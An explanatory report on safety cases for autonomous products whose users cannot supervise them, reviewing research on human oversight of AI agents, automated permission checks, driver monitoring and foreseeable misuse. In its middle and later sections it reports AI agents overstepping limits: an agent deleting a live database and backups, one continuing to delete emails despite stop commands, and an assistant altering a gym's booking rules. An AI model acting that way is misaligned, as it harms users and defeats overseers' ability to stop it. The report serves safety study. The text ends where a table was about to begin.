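# Safety assurance for autonomous systems whose users cannot supervise them

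## What a safety case is and what it asks of the user

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Firms in the nuclear, aerospace and car industries write safety cases to satisfy themselves, and often a regulator, before they use a dangerous system. Engineers now also write them for autonomous systems, which make decisions without direct human control. These include self-driving vehicles, household robots, farm drones and AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like send messages, buy goods or change files.

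Many safety cases assume that a competent person will set the system up, watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. A power station operator has training, colleagues and a supervisor to call, while someone who buys a garden robot usually has only a manual and an app. A safety case for such a product needs a different argument wherever it would otherwise rely on a trained operator.

### The parts of the argument

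A safety case has three elements in the scheme that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used in their argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence is factual material such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A top claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to settle, so the writer keeps splitting it into sub-claims until a piece of evidence can directly support or refute each one. A claim that the writer does not justify becomes an assumption.

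A robot lawnmower, for example, leaves its charging station on a schedule and cuts the grass inside a loop of wire laid round the lawn. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and the mower's main hazard is a turning blade within reach of a hand or foot. A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm, whether a person, a device or a rule in software. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the writer has accounted for all the safeguards.

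Robomow's *User Guide* (2021) describes several safeguards built into the mower. Sensors stop the blade within two seconds when someone lifts or tilts the mower or when it hits an obstacle, and a red stop control on the body does the same. An engineer can test a sub-claim about any of these safeguards, for example by lifting the mower a few hundred times and timing how long the blade takes to stop. But the obstacle sensor reacts only to a collision, so the blade may still be turning for up to two seconds after the mower hits someone's foot. The sensor alone therefore cannot support a claim that the mower will not cut anyone.

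Robomow instructs its customers to keep children, pets and bystanders indoors while the mower runs, and to stop it if anyone enters the area. If the lawn is open to the street or a neighbour's land, they must fence it or be present the whole time. A user guide is not a safety case, but these instructions show which safeguards the maker (the firm that designs the system and puts it on the market) has assigned to the user (the person who puts it to work and is nominally in charge of it). In the same guide, Robomow promises buyers that they can enjoy their free time while the mower mows the lawn, but buyers who do so are not watching it.

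The household's part would be a sub-claim that "the householder will notice a child on the lawn and stop the mower in time". This is an assumption unless somebody has tested it with householders. Bloomfield and colleagues advise writers and reviewers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold, and two sorts apply here. One is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as the householder being at work during mowing hours. The other is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as only the maker's technicians having ever tried the stop control.

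A safety case that overestimates the user can greatly understate the residual risk. As an invented example, suppose children walk on to lawns 100 times while mowers are running, and the safety case is based on householders stopping the mower 95 times, which leaves five occasions for the sensors to handle. If householders are watching only half the time, and reach the stop control in time on half of those occasions, they stop the mower 25 times. That leaves 75 occasions for the sensors, fifteen times as many as in the safety case.

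### From nuclear plants to autonomous systems

Safety cases come from the UK nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. They suit regulators who set goals and let the firm show how it meets them, instead of prescribing a design. A traditional safety case follows the system from first concept to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because the test flights went well. Since 2024, the UK AI Security Institute has researched safety cases for the most capable AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think this newer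 work has borrowed too little from the older discipline.

For autonomous systems, the University of York publishes a step-by-step method called SACE. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out eight stages:

1. Define the operating context. This includes the operating limits: the places, conditions and actions within which the maker designed the system to work. (SACE's term is "operational domain model", and car engineers say "operational design domain".)
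2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Specify how the system must behave to keep those scenarios acceptably safe.
4. Turn that behaviour into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design against the requirements.
6. Find and manage the failures that the design itself introduces.
7. Show that the system stays safe when it strays outside its operating limits.
8. Verify that the finished system meets its requirements.

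In the second stage, for example, the engineer compares the system's actual surroundings with the system's model of them for each decision it can take. In one SACE example, a robot following a path through a building fails to detect an object in its way and continues at the same speed into a collision. Similarly, the mower could be following its weekly schedule and keep its course when a child is on the grass.

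Hawkins and colleagues point out that traditional systems often depend on a human operator to cope with surprises, while an autonomous system has to cope with them itself. Their method still allows a human role at two stages. In the first stage, the writer may divide responsibility between the system and a human who monitors and intervenes, if the division is clear. In the seventh, the system may hand control to a human where possible. They warn that people need time to regain control (a driver took about 35 seconds to steer stably again), that people are bad at monitoring, and that their skills fade. They add that people may override a system that was behaving safely, or be unsure who is in charge.

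They also observe that the people who bear a risk are often not the people who judge it acceptable. For example, Robomow makes the householder responsible for warning neighbours that they may be injured if they step on to the lawn.

York researchers have extended the approach beyond autonomous machines. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument for AI systems that takes a whole-system approach. For a consumer product, the whole system has to include the user.

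*Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a standard from the American body UL that engineers call UL 4600, assumes that the product works without human supervision. It does not cover how vigilant a driver is or whether the driver can take over properly, but it does cover foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The standard also applies to farm machinery and light drones. It prescribes the topics a safety case must address but does not set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk.

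A maker can use UL 4600 to argue that a product needs no human supervision. If the product does need supervision, the standard doesn't help the maker show that someone will provide it. UL 4600 also concerns systems that physically move, so it was not written for an AI agent that handles email.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, argue that the difficulty goes deeper than the scope of one standard. They say the terminology of industry safety standards still carries assumptions from human-supervised vehicles, and that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. UK regulators seem to want evidence that operators can intervene effectively, and also safety mechanisms that allow for the absence of oversight. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development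 of Robotics* that participants from six regulatory and assurance bodies called for both at a 2024 workshop on inspection robots. Those robots inspect railways, piers and nuclear sites, where a firm can choose and train its operators, whereas the maker of a garden robot can't choose or train the people who use it.

### The three duties of supervision

Supervising an autonomous system means configuring it, monitoring it, and overriding it when it goes wrong. These duties arise at different times and require different abilities, so a safety case needs a separate claim for each.

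Configuring a mower takes more care than the advertising suggests. Under Robomow's instructions, the person setting it up must leave three metres of straight wire in front of the charging station, measure the slopes, keep the mower 1.2 metres from ditches and water, and add a rigid edge at least 15 centimetres high near a road or a children's play area. They must also choose mowing hours when nobody is likely to be on the grass. Setup mistakes can stay hidden for months, because a mower with a badly placed wire still cuts grass normally until it slides into a pond.

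Monitoring lasts as long as the machine runs and is nearly always uneventful. Overriding is rare and urgent. On the mower, it means pressing a large red control, which takes no skill, but the person must be within reach of it.

A novice is a user without the training to perform these three duties reliably. Manufacturers' manuals differ in how they treat novices. Toro names residential homeowners as the intended users of its robot mower and makes them responsible for operating it safely. Husqvarna excludes people who lack experience and knowledge, unless someone responsible for their safety has supervised or instructed them. A novice who lives alone is also the responsible person. STIHL says that only people who fully understand the manual should set up or operate its mower, and recommends that a dealer install it. Dealer installation is a real safeguard for configuration. The manuals' other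 provisions leave all three duties with the householder without making the householder any more able to perform them.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument against relying on training concerns people who were already trained. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, examined industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for emergencies.

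Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. These tasks are of two kinds, monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it.

Taking over needs skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after months of only watching, they may overshoot and correct as an inexperienced operator does. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time. Operators also usually have to take over because something is wrong, which is when the job demands more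 skill than usual.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the firm installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, then checking those decisions in real time is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" for the operator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on training.

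The argument draws on process control, and not all of it applies to a garden. Loss of manual skill hardly matters when the override is a single button. The point about vigilance applies more strongly, because operators in industrial plants were paid to watch the display and garden users are not.

Bainbridge expected people to stay substantially involved and did not want to remove them altogether. The paper's remedies are practice on simulators, well-designed alarms, a period of manual control in each shift and, where stopping is simple and cheap, automatic shutdown. Most of these require an employer. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and says the plant should not be built if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

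### A householder, a smallholder and an office worker

The duties that users cannot perform vary with the person and the product. The expectations below are based on the work each duty involves, and only trials with these users can confirm them.

The householder with a mower can probably manage the override when standing beside it. Monitoring is the duty most likely to fail, because the householder bought the machine so that they wouldn't have to be there while it mowed. Configuring falls between the two, because many people can lay a boundary wire but fewer will measure a slope or revisit the mowing schedule when the school holidays begin.

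A smallholder who sprays a field with a drone is in some ways better placed, because the flight is short, the drone is in view, and the smallholder knows the land. Configuring the drone is harder. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour with gusts of up to 20, but is held to a simpler limit of 12 to leave a margin. Someone who judges the wind by looking at the trees cannot apply any of those figures. Overriding the drone is harder still. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that an operator can simply shut down from those that somebody has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in the air. Cutting a drone's motors makes it fall, and flying it home by hand takes skill that fades while the autopilot does the flying.

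The office worker who installs an AI agent faces the reverse problem. Stopping the agent may take one click, but to configure it, the worker must decide which accounts and files it may access, often before knowing what it will try to do with them. Monitoring the agent is almost exactly the impossible task Bainbridge described, because the agent can take steps faster than the worker can read them. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentator's essay, makes this connection for office work in general, where agents do the job and a human is meant to watch and step in. By the time the worker notices a mistaken message, the recipient may already have it, so stopping the agent then is too late to count as a safeguard.

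A trained operator inside an organisation can also fail at all three duties, but the organisation can test its operators, limit their shifts, drill them on a simulator and replace those who cannot cope. A maker who sells to the public has no such control over who takes charge of the product or how attentive they are.

### Proving the claim or replacing it

A safety case for these products therefore cannot assume that the user will notice a problem and intervene. To prove this, the writer needs evidence from the kind of people who will buy the product, in the places where they will use it and with their usual distractions. Noticing the problem, choosing the right response and acting in time each need separate evidence. Some claims may well meet this standard. For example, a householder standing next to a mower that has begun to shake will very likely press the red control.

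Where the proof fails, the maker has to provide another safeguard. It can tighten the operating limits so that the hazard does not arise. It can choose a safer default, the setting in force if the user changes nothing. It can build the system to enter a safe state by itself, a condition it can stay in without causing harm, such as landed, halted or waiting for an answer. Or it can provide a remote supervisor, a person or automated check, run by the maker or a service firm, that supervises the system for a user who cannot.

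The replacement also needs evidence, since Bainbridge's question about who notices a failed alarm applies to it too, but it usually gives the engineer something definite to measure. Suppose the mower's maker drops the claim that a parent will stop the machine and fits a sensor that detects people at a distance. If a child can run towards the mower at three metres a second and the blade takes two seconds to stop, the sensor has to detect the child at least six metres away, and further if the mower is moving towards the child or its software needs time to react. If the sensor cannot detect people that far away, the maker needs a blade that stops sooner or a guard that keeps feet away from it.

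## Checking whether users can supervise the system

A maker that wants to count the user as a safeguard has to test the user much as it would test a sensor. The tester introduces faults without warning while the user is supervising the system, and counts how often the user prevents the harm.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates three things such a test can measure. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as opening a file or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted fault, and it is the only one of the three that supports a claim that the user is a safeguard.

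Each duty needs its own version of the test. For configuring, the tester lets people set the product up unaided and then checks whether their settings would block the planted hazards. For monitoring, the tester must introduce the fault after a long stretch in which nothing went wrong, because that is when real faults occur. For overriding, the tester measures the time from when the fault becomes visible to when the system reaches a safe state, which may be some time after the user presses the button.

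The best recent evidence concerns AI agents and partly automated cars. Until someone runs similar trials with mowers and drones, anyone writing a safety case for them has to reason by analogy.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. For example, a coding agent shows the user each command before running it, and the user allows or refuses it. This combines monitoring with overriding, but it may not be enough to justify listing "the user approves every action" as a safeguard in a safety case.

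Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of that claim using the company's own coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

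The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits Bainbridge's point that attention fades quickly when little happens. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. The cause hardly matters for a safety case. If real users answer 50 prompts in a session, the relevant figure for the later prompts is 5%, and the 13.6% average overstates how many dangerous commands they would block.

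In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. It is stronger evidence alongside the fact that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, but they are evidently reading them.

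The experiment has limits. Anthropic makes both the agent and the automated check, and published the results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no projects of their own to lose and probably looked less carefully than someone whose family photographs were at stake. But professional testers can presumably read a shell command, which most office workers can't. These two differences bias the result in opposite directions, and the study cannot show which effect is larger.

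Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting records from a live database, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's findings only weakly, because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

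### Two safeguards that miss the same commands

A system can use both safeguards, with the automated check first and a person second. The check misses 11% of dangerous commands and people miss 86%, so if the two fail independently, about 9.5% should get past both.

The experiment can test that assumption. Anthropic reports that the check alone blocked 800 commands and that people alone blocked 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

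| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone lets 116 dangerous commands through, and adding the human reviewer reduces that to 110. If the two failed independently, the testers would have blocked 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. They blocked 6, or 5%. If each session counts as a separate trial, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. The most likely explanation is that commands the check misses also tend to look harmless to people.

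Here the mistake throws the estimate off by only ten commands, because people caught so few to begin with. The error would be larger with a better reviewer. Suppose a reviewer blocks 80% of all dangerous commands but only 30% of those the check misses. The safety case would predict that 23 of the 116 get through, when 81 would. The writer therefore needs the user's success rate on faults that the other safeguards miss, and the tester has to plant faults of that kind to measure it.

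One objection is that these testers had to review every command. A person who saw only the few commands that the check marked as uncertain might pay more attention.

### Plainer questions and fewer of them

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

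Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. This is good evidence that a novice's approval can be useful. The figure may be too low, because 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the call. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%.

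But the conditions were favorable for supervision. More than a third of the actions were overreach, while a real agent might go days without doing anything wrong. The study took about 11 minutes, and supervising was the participants' only job.

In a second group, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions go ahead and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, although it should have done better than the first if fewer prompts made people more careful. A longer trial might give a different result, but a writer can't assume that a person behind an automated check will be more alert.

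The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code inside the script to run. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

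### Finding faults in work that looks finished

A permission prompt at least shows the user the dangerous action. Monitoring is harder when an agent returns finished work that looks right.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python six programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks, or 39%. The rate was 16.7% for self-rated beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Previous experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

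The researchers also traced where the checking failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the compulsory check. In 40, they examined something specific to the task, and in 35 of those this produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. A maker that logged whether users had checked the work would report 92%, although users fixed 39% of the defects.

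One task shows why extra checking often failed. The agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but a person has to ask what could go wrong with a bill to think of that test.

Participants' alertness also seemed to wear off quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. Still, testers have reason to plant faults after a run of successes, since a fault planted soon after a visible failure may overstate how watchful users usually are.

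The results were no more reassuring for everyday tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent. Person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

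The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A new group of twelve found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A maker that tested the display by speed or user satisfaction would have concluded that it made supervision safer.

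Field data suggest that scrutiny declines over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would make the extra approvals reasonable, but the study didn't directly measure its quality. Habit probably still plays some part. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping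 review when they were in a hurry.

### Drivers who monitor partial automation

Partially automated cars offer some of the best evidence on how ordinary people monitor a machine that nearly always works. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers are better placed to do this than most users of autonomous products because they have passed a driving test, are sitting at the controls, and are risking their own lives.

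*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo. The researchers divided them into three groups because software updates changed the system during the study. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the automation on than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

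The second study followed 14 drivers new to partial automation as they used it in a Tesla. The car measured their attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings, and finally stopped and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%.

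Drivers had learned the timing of the reminders. They looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each alert, and they nudged the wheel in time to stop it escalating. A maker that tracked only escalations, the second of those numbers, might wrongly conclude that drivers had learned to pay attention. A click on an agent's "approve" button is similarly weak evidence of attention, because people can learn to click without thinking.

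Lapses like these can kill people. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in which Ford cars in that mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, and Ford's driver monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road. NTSB investigators blamed one of the crashes, in Philadelphia, on alcohol and distraction stemming from overreliance on the system and misuse of it. That driver was also about 27 mph over the speed limit, so the crash is weak evidence about sober, law-abiding users. But some buyers of any consumer product will use it drunk, so a claim about "the user" has to cover them too.

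The design of a product can change how people supervise it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of drivers about cars that let them make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Drivers who had such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Drivers may not do on the road what they say in a survey, so a maker would need to measure their behaviour before relying on it.

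### Choosing settings that prevent harm

In principle, good configuration can make up for poor monitoring, because rules still apply when the user is tired. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 people, who wrote their rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

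The participants with rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was at work. They approved 67% of the overreach that these rules sent back to them, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach overall than the people who had no rules and reviewed each action separately. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved so much of it. They felt as much in control as the other groups did, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

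The rule on private information is an especially clear test because every action it covered in the scripted day went beyond the task. Choosing "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, and ten of the 35 people chose it. The others' choices were understandable because they didn't know what the agent would try to do, but buyers of a real agent don't know that either.

Experienced users often make the opposite mistake. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether. A tester should check what users' settings permit, because the users may not know.

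### Stopping the system in time

The evidence on overriding comes mostly from accidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved agents working largely on their own. In 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the system or hand the problem to a human. These numbers cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

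Some of the failures happened too fast for anyone to stop. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but that also allowed it to delete data. An assessor can rule out human override as a safeguard against failures this fast without testing the user's reactions.

In another incident, a director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent begin to delete the contents of an email inbox and used a phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. The agent continued until the director reached a computer and shut down the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. The director was an expert who noticed the problem, chose the right response and acted on it, but the stop command failed. A test of whether users can override a system therefore has to include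 the product as well as the person.

Overriding can work when the person is watching closely and the task moves slowly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling down to read the full terms. However, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

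### Experience and expertise

Makers may hope that novices will become good supervisors with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that people do change how they supervise. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

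Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble and intervene. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. New users also had less reason to interrupt, because the default settings already made the agent wait for their approval. The data show that people supervise differently with experience, but not that they prevent more harm. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it.

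Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than practice with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task. Novices reached verified success (backed by firm evidence such as passing tests) in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7%.

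The consequences of giving up depend on the product. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned only if it failed and produced no code, so users who gave up usually left little behind. A smallholder who gives up on a drone in mid-flight, or an office worker who closes the laptop when an agent has moved half the files, may leave the system in a worse state than if the task had been finished or never started.

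In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations did nearly as well as people in software jobs, which seems to conflict with the finding in the same data that novices did much worse than everyone else. Those outside software reached verified success 29% of the time, against 34% for those in software jobs, and at least partial success 88% of the time, against 89%.

The two results are consistent because expertise is rated for each task. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert at the task of producing a reconciliation script if they can state exactly which rules the script must enforce. The same accountant might be a novice when the agent offers to reorganise the firm's backups. A maker therefore has to recruit test participants who lack knowledge of the task they will supervise, rather than selecting them by job title or general confidence with computers.

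These figures are imperfect evidence about safety. The model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them, and a session that is going badly may make anyone look less expert. The study also did not measure harm prevention, which is different from success at a task.

### The dispute over human approval

In August 2026, Australian news media reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to keep a human involved to review, approve and monitor what the agent does.

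In its February study, Anthropic argued against rules that make humans approve every action, which it expected to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but academic researchers have similar doubts. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip an approval step, that the step may be missing for the one action that matters, and that people may start approving actions without checking them. They want to keep approval but stop people assuming that it prevents these failures.

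The first part of the Australian advice is sound whichever side is right about approval, because an agent without access to sensitive accounts can do less damage even if its user is inattentive. The evidence for the second part is mixed. Yan's participants blocked well over half of the overreach when the prompts were plain and the bad actions frequent, while Anthropic's testers blocked about one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the session went on. An individual still loses little by following the advice, since it gives them some chance of catching a mistake. In the gym case, a prompt asking whether to remove another customer from the waiting list might well have worked, because anyone could understand it.

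A safety case has to estimate the chance that users will catch a dangerous action. User supervision is most likely to deserve credit when the product asks for only a few decisions with serious consequences, explains them in plain language, and puts them to someone who understands the task. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Even in these cases, the maker needs to measure how often users catch the faults that its automated check misses. When users face a long stream of routine prompts, the best available estimate is that they catch about 5% of dangerous actions. At that rate they would miss 950 out of 1,000, so the other safeguards have to be almost as strong as they would be if nobody were watching.

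## Predicting how novices will misuse the system

Tests of supervision show how users respond to faults the tester has thought of. The writer of a safety case also has to predict the dangerous things users will do themselves, such as switching off a sensor or lending someone an account. Machinery engineers have a procedure for listing this foreseeable misuse before a product goes on sale.

The procedure comes from ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The standard defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, and counts misuse as reasonably foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" (ISO, 2010). Designers therefore still need to consider users who ignore the manual if people predictably do so.

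The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 still applies. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by the risk assessment software vendor IBF Solutions, two drafts of a replacement failed to win approval and a third went out for comment in August 2026. The preview of the third draft in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) has the same definition of foreseeable misuse. The second draft, ISO (2025), is still useful for its detailed guidance on how to look for misuse. The objections that IBF describes concerned guards on moving parts and the meaning of "tolerable risk", not this guidance.

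### The procedure

Simplified, the procedure has four steps:

1. State the intended use.
2. Describe the people who will really use the product, and everyone who may be near it.
3. List the tasks at every stage of the product's life, from unpacking to repair and disposal.
4. For each task, ask what a hurried or untrained person would do and what harm could follow.

For an agricultural spray drone, the intended use might be to spray a mapped field that contains no people, in light wind, with a load of liquid below a stated weight. Each condition suggests a misuse. Someone will spray in too much wind or with people in the field, or will carry something other than liquid. The manual also helps, because every "do not" in it describes a misuse the maker has already predicted.

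The description of users should include their training, experience and physical abilities. Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025) describes one new spray drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI as ideal for beginners, so a safety case for that drone can't reasonably assume an experienced pilot. Even a skilled pilot may be in a hurry, because farmers often work to tight seasonal deadlines (Caixin Global, *China's Agricultural Drone Makers Pivot to Smarter Navigation as Size Race Ends*, 2025).

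ISO's draft divides bystanders into people who know the machine's hazards well, people who know only the site's safety rules, and visitors or members of the public, including children, who may know neither. On a farm these might be the helper who refills the tank, a seasonal fruit picker and a neighbour's child. CEN/CENELEC's *Child Safety* (2009), a guide for people who write European standards, covers children up to 14 and includes products not meant for them but within their easy reach, a description that fits a drone parked in an open barn.

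The draft names fifteen kinds of task that the designer must consider, few of which are part of normal operation. The others include programming, clearing a blockage, restarting after an unplanned stop, finding faults and cleaning. Novices are likely to be least prepared for these tasks, and some of them bring people's hands close to the moving parts.

ISO's examples of misuse are good prompts for the last step. They include lapses of concentration, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the "path of least resistance", pressure to keep the machine running, the behaviour of children, and inexperienced people disabling a safety function by accident. Designers must also consider why someone might defeat a safeguard on purpose, for instance because it slows the work, is hard to use or prevents a task.

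A single engineer will miss things that a farmer or a repair technician would think of. Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards on applying ISO 12100 makes the manufacturer responsible for the risk assessment and recommends that a team with varied knowledge and experience carry it out.

### A worked list for a spray drone

The table below illustrates the last two steps for a spray drone. A real list would be several times longer. The last column shows whether each misuse has been recorded or is only a reasonable guess.

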